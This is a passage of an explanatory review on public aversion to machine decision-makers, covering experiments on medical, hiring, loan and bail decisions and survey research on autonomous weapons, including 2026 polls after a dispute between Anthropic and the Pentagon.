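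Bigman and Gray ran a more direct test by varying the perceived mind of a human decision-maker, Colonel Jones. They described him to 485 people as high or low in agency, and as high or low in experience. High agency raised his permissibility rating from 2.71 to 3.27, and high experience raised it from 2.76 to 3.24. So a description of someone's mind can affect whether people would let him decide. But even with low agency, the colonel was rated much higher than CompNet, which got 1.90 in the earlier study. This hints that people also object to the machine for some other reason, though the two ratings come from different samples.

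### Three attempts to reduce the aversion

Bigman and Gray next looked for ways to make a machine more acceptable, using Jason's operation each time. They call the results of the first two attempts, Studies 7 and 8, relatively inconclusive and advise interpreting them with caution.

In Study 7, 100 people chose who should decide. HealthComp got 4 votes, Dr. Jones alone got 32, and Dr. Jones advised by HealthComp got 64. Most people evidently accept a machine as an adviser, as they did in the Quinnipiac poll on medical scans eight years later. The study is small and has no comparison group, and participants only picked an option, so we can't tell how much more acceptable they found the advised doctor.

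Study 8 tried to make a machine seem to have feelings. Half of its 240 participants heard HealthComp claim in an expressive voice to have emotions, while the others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. The expressive version raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mediation analysis suggested that the increase in perceived mind raised permissibility, while something else about the expressive version lowered it. Bigman and Gray suspect the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about a machine that seems almost human. Most listeners also weren't convinced that the machine had feelings, since 1.95 is still a low score. The mind explanation therefore still lacks a good experimental test on machines.

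In Study 9, 201 people learned the success rates of a doctor, Dr. Jones, and a machine, HealthComp, and chose directly between them. When both rates were 75 percent, 7 percent chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75 percent, 72 percent chose the machine.

This gives a rough measure of how much people value a human decision-maker. At equal success rates, nearly everyone preferred the doctor, which fits the definition of algorithm aversion. But for most people, a success rate 20 percentage points higher outweighed that preference. The remaining 28 percent either had a stronger preference for the doctor or didn't believe the figures.

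In the other half of the study, 482 people each rated only one decision-maker, with a success rate of either 75 or 95 percent. HealthComp's average rating was 2.49 and Dr. Jones's was 2.94, and the higher success rate made no reliable difference. Bigman and Gray see this as a sign of how persistent the aversion is, but the higher rate did not reliably help the doctor either. People seem to have found a success rate hard to use without another to compare it with. If so, their indifference to the machine's expertise had little to do with its being a machine.

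### One good result is not a track record

The permissibility questions are about who should make "these decisions", in the plural, so a participant who knows that Jason recovered may still worry about the next child. Holding the result of one case constant therefore doesn't control for how accurate people expect the machine to be in others.

In RAND's *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) gave 5,000 Americans two stories. In one, a well-qualified job applicant was turned down, and in the other, someone was wrongly denied unemployment benefits on suspicion of fraud. Either people or an AI algorithm made the decisions. In the job story, 65 percent thought the process unfair when the algorithm decided, compared with 23 percent when people did. In the benefits story, the figures were 70 and 42 percent.

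The benefits result is somewhat inflated, because people who had already read about an algorithm rejecting the job applicant judged the next algorithm more harshly. Among people whose first story was about humans, the gap was still large, at 65 versus 40 percent.

Respondents also expected the algorithm to make more mistakes. In the job story, 80 percent agreed that the algorithm might not identify the best candidates, compared with 60 percent for human recruiters. In the benefits story, 72 percent thought the algorithm might make too many incorrect decisions, compared with 56 percent for officials. They suspected humans and algorithms of bias about equally, and when Treyger and colleagues later asked them to compare the two in general, most said AI was less biased. People can evidently believe a machine is less biased than a human and still find its decisions less fair. Doubts about accuracy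 are probably part of the reason, as in the bail study.

People may also expect a machine to have different moral priorities. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report four studies with 2,604 participants on AI systems that give ethical advice. People expected such systems to be more utilitarian (roughly, more willing to harm a few for the greater good) and distrusted utilitarian advisers. Someone with this expectation could approve of HealthComp's decision about Jason and still not want HealthComp to make the next one.

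In a stricter test, *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) showed participants the whole track record. 179 Mechanical Turk workers looked at ten loan applicants, one at a time. For each, they saw a prediction of whether the applicant would repay, guessed whether it was right, and then learned the outcome. Some were told that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others that a statistical model had. Both groups otherwise saw the same record, in which four of the ten predictions were wrong by design.

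Participants rated the model's predictions as less fair than the analyst's by about a third of a standard deviation (the typical spread of the answers). In Bigman and Gray's first six studies, the gaps were larger, from about 0.6 to 1.6 standard deviations. The gap could be smaller here because participants saw the record, because the stakes were lower, or because they were asked whether a prediction was fair rather than whether a machine should decide about a life. Participants also rated the model as less accurate, although they had just seen its complete record, with exactly as many correct predictions as the analyst's.

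Mok and colleagues found no significant difference between the model and the analyst before the first wrong prediction. The gap appeared after the first error and depended on the type of error. In half of the experiment, all four mistakes fell on women who had repaid their loans. There, the first error lowered the model's fairness rating more than the analyst's, and one participant called the analyst who had predicted default for every woman "very fair". When the mistakes were spread over both sexes, the two ratings fell by amounts that did not differ reliably.

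In this task, people judged a machine's mistakes more harshly than a human's, but showed no clear objection to the machine before it made any. Bigman and Gray's participants objected to the machine even when the operation succeeded. These findings could both hold if people reject a machine without evidence of failure when a child's life is at stake, but only after seeing it fail when the decision is about a loan.

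### Small samples, imaginary computers

Bigman and Gray's main result is unlikely to be due to chance. They planned for roughly 120 people per version, enough to detect a medium-sized difference, and most of the differences they found were larger. The sample is a more serious concern, because online workers may be less averse to machines than the general public. RAND also found a wide gap in a much larger sample chosen to represent the US population, though for different decisions.

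The machines were fictional. Most people know roughly how a person becomes a doctor and what happens to a reckless one, but participants did not know who built HealthComp, how it was tested, or who answers for its mistakes. The name CompNet also sounds like Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Some of the participants' aversion may therefore have come from comparing a familiar institution with an unknown device.

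Most participants earned 20 or 30 cents for judging a stranger's case, and Bigman and Gray acknowledge that the aversion could be weaker or stronger if the patient were the participant's own child. Bigman and Gray also did not test non-moral decisions, so they could not show that the aversion is specific to moral ones. The results for hiring and loans suggest that it extends beyond them.

Newer experiments use AI systems that people may have used themselves. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) covers two studies with 2,658 participants, who judged how socially appropriate it was for a human or a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) to make certain choices on someone's behalf. The choices came from economic games in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money. Participants objected to the model when it offered the other player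 less than half and that player had no way to respond, and when its offer was unfair to the person it represented, but they accepted that it could reject an offer.

This aversion is more selective than the one Bigman and Gray found, but dividing a sum of money is also a much less serious matter than operating on a child. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a modestly sized study, examined influence, which is a separate question because a person may be persuaded by a machine's argument and still not want it to decide. AI recommendations with reasons swayed participants' moral judgements about as much as social pressure from humans did, while recommendations without reasons had less effect.

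These experiments differ too much from Bigman and Gray's to show whether the gap has shrunk since 2018. Repeating the surgery and drone stories with the same scale would help show whether it has, and would also test whether perceived mind explains the gap. In 2018, participants rated the machines' capacity for thought at about 2.5 out of 5. If people now rate it higher, the gap should have narrowed, particularly for the successful operation, where perceived agency accounted for most of the gap. If they rate it higher but object just as strongly, the explanation leaves out something important.

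## What do people think a human adds, and when do they prefer a machine?

If people reject machines because machines seem to lack a mind, it is still unclear what a hospital or court could do about it. Psychologists have proposed more specific explanations, each about something people expect from a human but not from a machine. Researchers can test these explanations because they differ in what should make the aversion go away.

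| What people think a human adds | What should remove the aversion, if this is right |
|---|---|
| Attention to what is unusual about a person | A machine that tailors its decisions to the individual |
| Attention to qualities that numbers leave out | A machine that notices those qualities and sees them in context |
| Reluctance to trade one person's good for another's | A machine that does more than maximise a measured result |
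| Freedom to depart from the rules, for example out of mercy | A machine that can make exceptions |
| Someone to hold to account | A person who must answer for what the machine decides |

### The fear of being treated as an average patient

In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) attribute much of the aversion to medical AI to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine is less able than a human to account for a patient's own characteristics and circumstances. A woman with an unusual combination of symptoms might accept that a program is right about most patients and still doubt that it will be right about her.

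Their experiments support this explanation. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more strongly. Resistance disappeared when the experimenters described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, and when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

But people who read about John Smith's bail or the operation on Jason were also judging someone else's case, and they still objected to the machine. Either they put themselves in the stranger's place, or something other than uniqueness neglect bothered them. Involving a doctor doesn't always help either. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), 2,280 people read identical advice under different labels. They rated it less reliable and less empathetic when they thought it came from AI, or from a human and AI together, than when they thought it came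 from a physician.

Three of the 2019 experiments varied how well the machine performed. Participants compared a human provider with a second provider, either human or computer, for a skin cancer screening, the assessment of a possible emergency, or the fitting of a pacemaker. They answered on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. When a human and a computer had equal records, participants leaned towards the human. But Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, point out that participants preferred the computer once its record was better. The average ratings were between 4.64 and 5.25 when the computer's record was slightly better, and between 5.48 and 5.97 when it was much better.

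Longoni and colleagues originally claimed that participants resisted medical AI even when it performed better. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020), they explain that they meant a relative reluctance, since a better-performing computer attracted people less than a human who was better by the same margin. Pezzo and Beckstead agree with them that accuracy can outweigh the dislike of a machine, but in a 2020 rejoinder they warn that other researchers could still cite the experiments as evidence that people resist AI however accurate it is.

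The reply also gives figures from an experiment in which people chose among three providers that differed in type, accuracy and price. Being a machine lowered a provider's appeal by an average of 29.8 points, and type mattered most to people's choices, narrowly ahead of accuracy. But accuracy ranged only from 81 to 87 percent, and it would probably have mattered more if the best machine had been right 99 percent of the time. The effect of being a machine also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 52.2 points. If preferences were roughly normally distributed, about 28 percent of people favoured the machine when accuracy and price were equal.

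Patients may overestimate what they would lose if AI replaced their doctor. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) note that people who expect AI to misunderstand their circumstances rarely ask how well human doctors understand them. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found in experiments with 2,699 people that people see algorithms as black boxes, but wrongly believe they understand how doctors decide.

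### Being reduced to a number

When Google's People Analytics department proposed using algorithms for hiring and promotion, the company's engineers rejected the idea, even though management could show that the algorithms were equally accurate and more efficient. The head of the department concluded that Google should "let people make people decisions".

Newman, Fast and Harmon recount this episode in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020) and offer an explanation that could apply to it. They think people expect an algorithm to turn everything about an employee into numbers, lose qualities such as leadership in the process, and assess the remaining information without its context.

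In the first experiment, 199 people read that a company had promoted or laid off half of its workforce. They rated the process's fairness 4.92 out of 7 when managers chose the workers and 4.21 when an algorithm did. They thought both paid about the same attention to quantities such as hours worked, but that the algorithm paid less attention to leadership, attitude and potential (4.53 versus 5.43 for managers). But on average, they guessed that the algorithm used 7.5 factors in total and the managers 6.0.

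If this is why people object, telling them that the algorithm considers such qualities should help. Newman and colleagues tested this with 1,654 employees of a large private university, who knew that changes to personnel policy were coming. Each employee read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay, in which either a human resources team or an algorithm used either numerical measures or personal qualities. Employees rated the processes based on personal qualities 0.28 points fairer than the numerical ones, and the human team 0.17 points fairer than the algorithm. Hearing that the algorithm considered personal qualities did not reliably narrow the gap between it and the team.

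The gap was much smaller than in the first experiment, although the employees had more reason to care. On average, they rated all four processes below the midpoint of 4, so they may have been objecting mostly to a new policy on layoffs and pay cuts. Most of the staff the researchers contacted did not take part.

Perhaps the employees did not believe that an algorithm could judge leadership. In another experiment, 197 students read a more detailed account of a performance review, in which employees recorded videos to put their sales figures in context. Either a manager or an algorithm trained to assess such videos reviewed both the videos and the figures. The students still thought the algorithm was less fair than the manager (3.87 versus 4.35) and more likely to reduce them to a number. A mediation analysis was consistent with the proposed sequence, in which people expect the algorithm to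 quantify, infer that it will miss the context, and conclude that it is unfair.

These experiments show that a description is not enough to dispel the belief. They do not show what would happen if people saw an algorithm take account of something about them that was not on any form. They also leave open whether people object to inaccuracy or to disrespect. Newman and colleagues mostly treat the objection as one about accuracy, because a process that leaves out relevant facts works from worse information. But they add that employees who are denied a promotion without anyone considering all their relevant qualities will probably feel disrespected. If disrespect is the objection, employees could be offended by an algorithm even if it chose the right person for every promotion.

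### Moral trade-offs and mercy

Some decisions have no known correct answer, so human and machine error rates cannot be compared. An example is whether a hospital should give its last bed to the younger patient or the sicker one.

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, propose that people object to algorithms making moral trade-offs because they expect algorithms to maximise some measured outcome. Their participants thought algorithms were more likely than humans to decide this way, and disapproved of it when the trade-off was moral. This fits Myers and Everett's finding that people expect artificial advisers to be utilitarian.

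In one of their experiments, the decision-makers were human employees trained to maximise outcomes. Participants objected to them too, so at least part of the objection was to a way of deciding that humans can also adopt. The explanation also implies that people would accept a machine that respected moral limits. The experiment cannot show this, because it changed only how the human decided.

*People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms* (Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2022) reports experiments with real money. In the first, people preferred a human with discretion to an algorithm that rigidly applied fairness principles chosen by humans. In the second, people valued the human's freedom to depart from those principles rather than the mere fact that a human was deciding.

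Discretion gives people hope of mercy, but it also permits favouritism. A judge who can release Smith because his family depends on him can also refuse because she dislikes his manner. If people prefer humans for their discretion, that preference should disappear when humans must follow the same rules as the machine, and the second experiment supports this. People should also accept a machine that can make exceptions, which the algorithm in these experiments could not do. Today's language models can respond to a plea that no rule covers, but people might see a machine's exception as a malfunction rather than as mercy.

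### Someone to answer for mistakes

A machine cannot be fired or imprisoned for a bad decision. If people want a human mainly so that someone can be held accountable, they should be satisfied with a person who takes responsibility for the machine's decisions, even if she adds nothing to them.

People blame machines as well as humans. Bonnefon and colleagues report that people get angry at machines that cause harm and hold them responsible, and even blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash. But when a partly automated car and the human in it both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people usually blame the human more than the car. Adding a human therefore changes who gets the blame, at least on the road. Bonnefon and colleagues could not explain this reversal and did not know whether it held for other decisions.

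These experiments measured blame after a crash, not whether people would have let the car drive. To test the explanation directly, researchers would have to keep the machine's decision the same and vary whether a named official must answer for it and whether that official could have changed it. People who want accountability may not be satisfied with a scapegoat who is punished for a decision she had no power to change.

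### When people choose the machine

In other experiments, people prefer the machine. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice on numerical estimates and forecasts when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did.

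An employee cannot ignore a dismissal the way someone can ignore advice. Newman and colleagues point out that people who use an algorithm become more willing to rely on it if they can adjust its results slightly. They tested whether such adjustments also reassure the people affected by the results. Participants read about a company that set bonuses by algorithm, by algorithm with adjustments of up to 10 percent by staff, by staff who could consult an algorithm, or by staff alone. On average, they rated the two processes led by an algorithm as less fair than the two led by humans. Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues (2023) found something similar in four studies of recruitment. People in the role of job applicants thought a process driven by an algorithm was less fair than one in which a human decided, with or without an algorithm's help.

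People affected by a decision sometimes favour the machine. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) describes a field experiment that Bai and colleagues (2020) ran in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. Some workers got their lists of items to collect from a computer terminal, and others got them from a human manager. Those who used the terminal thought their lists were fairer and picked items almost 20 percent more efficiently.

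Chugunova and Luhan ran their own experiment, with 362 participants, on the moral decision of how to divide money that people had earned. Participants earned tokens through luck (a virtual coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (a reasoning puzzle). The experimenters then paired them, and each person chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. The human was an anonymous participant who was paid a flat fee and told to be fair. The algorithm drew on 506 people's answers about what a fair division would be.

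Participants chose the algorithm over a human about 64 percent of the time. Fear of bias does not seem to be the reason. In one version, participants learned whether the others preferred a painting by Klee or one by Kandinsky, a trivial difference that can still lead people to favour their own group. The share choosing the algorithm hardly changed, whether or not the human shared their taste. But people have much less reason to suspect bias over taste in paintings than over race or sex, so we can infer little from this result about people who have experienced discrimination.

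After seeing the results, participants were slightly less satisfied with the algorithm's decisions than with the human's. In the full sample, the difference in perceived fairness was too small to be reliable. But when Chugunova and Luhan compared each person's own ratings of human and algorithmic decisions in the groups that had a choice, they found that participants rated the human's decisions about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale.

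The algorithm's decisions were also less coherent. Participants tolerated principles they did not share, such as splitting everything equally, but disliked decisions that mixed principles, for example by redistributing tokens earned through talent but not those won by luck. Mixed decisions scored about 1.4 points lower for fairness and 0.8 points lower for satisfaction. The algorithm handled each type of token separately, and 12 percent of its decisions were mixed, compared with 5 percent of the human ones. This difference would lower the algorithm's average ratings by at most a tenth of a point. The human's small advantage in satisfaction remained after Chugunova and Luhan accounted for mixed decisions.

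These participants wanted consistency, while those in the experiments by Jauernig and colleagues wanted freedom from rules. Both could be true if people like a decision-maker who can make exceptions but resent exceptions they cannot see the reason for. The alternatives here were an algorithm based on several hundred people's opinions and one anonymous stranger, with a few euros at stake. In Jason's case, they were HealthComp and a surgeon, and the decision concerned a child's life.

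Longoni and colleagues suggest that people might also prefer a machine when they need treatment for a stigmatised condition, such as a sexually transmitted disease. For a patient who is afraid of being judged, a doctor's capacity for feeling has drawbacks as well as benefits.

### People who expect a human to be biased

Human discretion is also less attractive to people who expect it to work against them. In a survey experiment on policing, Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, found that Black respondents were more favourable to automated decisions when the police force lacked Black officers. Bonnefon and colleagues cite several other studies in which the groups at risk of biased human decisions were among the least averse to machines.

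Drawing attention to human bias may similarly reduce resistance to AI in health care among people in general. In an interview for Lehigh University (2024), marketing professor Rebecca Wang discussed a study of hers that suggests this.

But people from minority groups do not always prefer the machine. Newman and colleagues found no ethnic differences in how much fairer people thought a human was than the algorithm, even among the university's employees, more than half of whom were not white. The employees may not have suspected their human resources department of prejudice, or they may not have thought about prejudice when they answered.

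People feel less outrage when a machine discriminates than when a human does, according to Bonnefon and colleagues, perhaps because a human might do it on purpose. Mok and colleagues' loan model received harsher fairness ratings for its errors about women, but this is compatible with the lower outrage, since people can think a program is unfair without being angry at it.

People who turn to a machine to escape prejudice may also be disappointed, because algorithms often learn from past human decisions, including biased ones. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the COMPAS risk tool was wrong about Black and white defendants at about the same rate, but that its mistakes about Black defendants were more likely to overstate their risk.

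### Capability and personal treatment

In the *Psychological Bulletin* article *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) proposed that people prefer AI to a human only if they think that the AI is more capable and that the decision does not call for personal treatment. Their meta-analysis combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants.

To compare studies that used different scales, they expressed each result as a standardised difference:

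d = (average for AI − average for human) / standard deviation of the answers

A positive d means people favoured AI. When both conditions held, d averaged 0.27. In all other cases it averaged −0.50, which is about the size of the fairness gap in Newman and colleagues' first experiment. The gaps in Bigman and Gray's first six studies were larger.

The two conditions explain much of the conflicting evidence. Unlike a numerical forecast, a diagnosis needs to take account of the person who asked for it. The redistribution experiment also fits, since the human saw little more than token counts and had hardly anything personal to consider. Even there, people who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human. Chugunova and Luhan suggest that these people expected a human to appreciate what it took to earn the tokens.

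Comparing studies cannot show that either condition causes the preference, because forecasts and diagnoses also differ in other ways, such as what is at stake. Experiments that changed one thing at a time give stronger evidence. In Longoni and colleagues' experiments, people were more favourable to the machine when it had a better record, and they no longer resisted it when its care was described as personalised.

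### Which objections could a better machine answer?

An objection to a machine's decision is about performance if the person would drop it on learning that the machine decides better than a human, and about principle if she would not. Uniqueness neglect is about performance, because the patient fears that the machine will get her case wrong. The fear of being reduced to a number is also mostly about performance, except for people who would find it degrading even if the number were right.

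Such objections could fade as AI improves, but being as good as a human may not be enough. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a representative survey in which Germans guessed that human experts are wrong in 20 to 30 percent of their predictions about loan defaults or reoffending, but demanded that a machine be wrong in less than 10 percent. In a representative sample of American drivers, the typical respondent thought they were among the best quarter of drivers and wanted a self-driving car to be even safer than that. People also have to learn of the improvement and believe it, and a description alone did not convince Newman and colleagues' participants.

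The objection to moral trade-offs is different because greater capability could strengthen it. Someone who dislikes a machine that maximises a measured result has no reason to prefer one that does so more effectively. Developers might meet this objection, and the desire for discretion, by changing how the machine decides. Both are objections of principle to a way of deciding, and neither requires a human decision-maker.

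Improving a machine's accuracy does least to address objections about accountability. A more accurate machine makes fewer mistakes, but a person harmed by one still has nobody to answer for it unless an institution makes someone responsible. Many people probably have some objections that greater accuracy would address and others that it wouldn't. In a survey reported in Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now*, respondents gave the AI's performance and the involvement of a clinician as the main reasons for their choices. Better software would improve the performance, but a hospital would still have to decide whether to keep a clinician involved.

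## Why do people want a human behind lethal force?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input after launch. The Israeli Harpy, for example, flies over an area looking for enemy radar. When it finds a signal that fits its programming, it dives at the source, and the people who launched it can no longer stop it. A remotely piloted drone may navigate and land by itself, but a human pilot decides what it hits.

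Even with an autonomous weapon such as the Harpy, engineers decide what counts as a target and a commander decides where to send it. People who object to autonomous weapons want a human to make the later decision about whom or what to attack. In a hybrid procedure, AI proposes targets for a person to approve, and that person may study each one or give only nominal sign-off.

### Opposition in 28 countries

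Public opinion has an unusual legal role in this debate. The Martens Clause, in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits means and methods of warfare contrary to the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons argue that using them against the public's wishes would violate the clause.

Ipsos surveyed 20,505 adults in 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021 for *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike current drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention. An average of 61 percent opposed the use of such weapons in war, and 21 percent favoured it. Opposition was also 61 percent in late 2018, up from 56 percent in January 2017, according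 to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019).

Opposition in the latest of these polls was highest in Sweden (76 percent), Turkey (73 percent) and Hungary (70 percent). India was the only country with a majority in favour (56 percent). The Indian and Turkish samples, however, were more urban, educated or affluent than the countries' populations. Opposition was higher among people aged 50 to 74 (69 percent) than among those under 35 (54 percent).

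Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons and let them give more than one. Two thirds of opponents, or about 40 percent of everyone polled, said that the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Fifty-three percent of opponents were concerned that the weapons would be "unaccountable", 42 percent worried about technical failures, and 24 percent said the weapons would be illegal.

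Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) cites these poll results as grounds for negotiating a ban. The organisation co-founded the campaign that commissioned the poll. The poll's introduction mentioned a UN review of "moral implications", which may have encouraged moral objections. The question also offered no alternative weapon, so a pacifist who opposes every missile would count as an opponent of autonomy.

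### Would people accept a more accurate weapon?

In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55 percent of American adults opposed autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz repeated a version of her question in a 2016 experiment, and opposition was lower among participants who were told that the weapon was more effective than the alternatives or would protect soldiers.

Carpenter disputed Horowitz's method in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that a question without context mixes people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons. He has a point, but adding a benefit to the question creates a different problem. Someone who accepts an autonomous weapon to save soldiers' lives may still think it wrong to let a machine choose whom to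 kill. To isolate that objection, an experiment has to stipulate that the human and the machine perform equally well.

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran an experiment with 999 Americans in June 2022. Participants read about a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. Its commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one. Neither option endangers UN troops, but either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents. Some participants were told only that this risk existed, while others also read figures on it from previous operations. All participants then chose which of the two drones to send.

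| Stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Prefer the autonomous drone (%) |
|---|---|
| None stated | 7 |
| Equal for both drones | about 13 |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | about 60 |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | about 65 |

The last three percentages are calculated from the published odds ratios. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the share choosing the autonomous drone. Stating that the risks were equal roughly doubled the odds, and a modest advantage for the autonomous drone then multiplied them by about ten. The further rise in the last row could be due to chance.

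When the risks were equal, nearly nine in ten participants wanted a human pilot, which fits the definition of algorithm aversion. But participants had to choose one or the other, so a person with a slight preference for the pilot counted the same as one who would never accept an autonomous drone. Many preferences must have been slight, because a majority chose the drone once it was modestly less dangerous to civilians. About a third of participants still chose the pilot when he was much more likely to hit civilians. They either objected to the drone on principle or did not believe the figures.

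This is a larger shift than Bigman and Gray found in their drone stories, perhaps because their participants learned the result of a single strike rather than an error rate.

Without such figures, people assume the machine is worse. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents put the risk of misidentification at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. Many participants in the main experiment wrote that they preferred the pilot for this reason. But even people who thought the two risks were equal tended to prefer the pilot. One participant wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

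Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about risk had much the same effect in all four countries, although overall support for autonomous weapons was higher in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

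### Who would answer for a wrongful death?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that using autonomous weapons is wrong because nobody could fairly be held responsible for the unlawful deaths they cause. In his view, a just war requires that someone can answer for such deaths. It would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, because they cannot control or foresee which target the weapon will choose, and the weapon cannot bear the blame because it is not a moral agent.

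Critics reply that programmers and commanders are responsible for what they do control, and can be culpable if they program or deploy a weapon without regard for the laws of war. Marcus Schulzke points out that armies already share responsibility in this way, since officers constrain what soldiers do and must answer for failing to prevent harm. Other critics doubt that a war is unjust merely because nobody can answer for a particular death.

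Command responsibility works well as an answer when a commander has been reckless, but not when a careful commander sends a well-tested weapon and it kills a family anyway, because nobody has done anything wrong. The same can happen when a careful pilot makes an honest mistake, but a court can at least ask the pilot why she fired. An officer who approves a machine's targets without time to check them would have little to tell the court. Sparrow's argument depends on control, so it is also an objection to nominal approval of this kind.

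Responsibility seems to matter less to the public than to philosophers. In one version of the Nigerian scenario, the two drones were equally risky and participants read that officers in the chain of command would be accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. That assurance did not make them significantly more willing to choose the autonomous drone. With only about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants may also have doubted that an army would punish its officers.

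In another survey of 1,037 Americans, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found that 57 percent thought legal accountability was harder to assign for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, and 55 percent thought the same of moral responsibility. Neither belief predicted which drone people preferred, and participants in the main experiment rarely mentioned responsibility unprompted. Many people evidently agree with this objection when a pollster raises it, as the Ipsos respondents did, but do not base their choice on it.

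### Does death by machine violate human dignity?

Peter Asaro in 2012 and Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, in 2013 argued that letting a machine decide to kill is dehumanising, even if the weapon is perfectly accurate. On this view, the machine treats its victim as a data point, with no understanding of what a life is worth. A soldier can hesitate or respond to a plea for mercy, and decide not to shoot.

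Critics reply that victims may not care whether a human or a machine kills them, and would care much more about not being killed by mistake. They add that soldiers often fall short of the ideal in the argument from dignity, and that its supporters seldom define dignity. The possibility of mercy is a better argument for having a soldier at a checkpoint than for having a distant pilot, because the pilot's target usually has no chance to plead. But a pilot can still see a child near the target and hold fire.

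Dombrovszki argues in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that almost every objection to these weapons applies equally to self-driving cars, which philosophers discuss much more constructively. The argument is persuasive for objections about responsibility, since a car can also cause a death that nobody foresaw. It is less persuasive for objections about dignity, because a weapon is meant to kill its target, whereas a car that kills a pedestrian has failed at its task.

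The public makes little use of the word "dignity". In the survey of 1,037 Americans, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between death by an autonomous drone and death by a piloted one, although 41 percent thought the autonomous killing less ethical. People who scored higher on a measure of concern for dignity were more likely to choose the pilot. But one of the measure's three items was agreement that only humans should be allowed to kill humans, which is nearly the same as preferring the pilot. Even these people often chose the autonomous drone when it was safer for civilians.

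*Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* examines another argument, based on respect for public opinion rather than for the victim. If most people find killing by machine revolting, that may be a reason not to do it, even if they can't explain why. This would bring perceived and normative legitimacy closer together, but the case for a ban would then depend on a revulsion that many people no longer feel when the machine makes fewer mistakes.

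### Opinion after the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, a deadline to grant the military broader access or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

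In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) of 1,976 American adults, conducted on 25 February, 79 percent said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The share was 81 percent among both Democrats and Republicans. Three quarters of respondents thought AI was not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Many of them could therefore change their minds if AI became more reliable.

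Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the dispute itself. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that 47 percent of registered voters sided with Anthropic in March and 31 percent with Hegseth. Anthropic had the support of 78 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans. The dispute also involved surveillance and whether a contractor may set conditions for the military, so these figures do not measure views on autonomous weapons alone. The Pentagon's spokesman also said publicly that it did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to DW.

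The answers also depend on how pollsters phrase the question. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a March survey of 2,200 adults for an advocacy group critical of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, found that 73 percent wanted US policy to require an operator's approval before an AI-powered system can kill. But only 57 percent of the same people opposed "ever" allowing AI weapons to decide alone to take a life, and 29 percent were in favour. Some respondents may want approval as a rule but allow for exceptions. Others may have misread the second question, which was worded as a yes-or-no question but offered degrees of agreement as answers.

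*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. The lowest-rated use in every country was an AI-controlled defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain (3.89).

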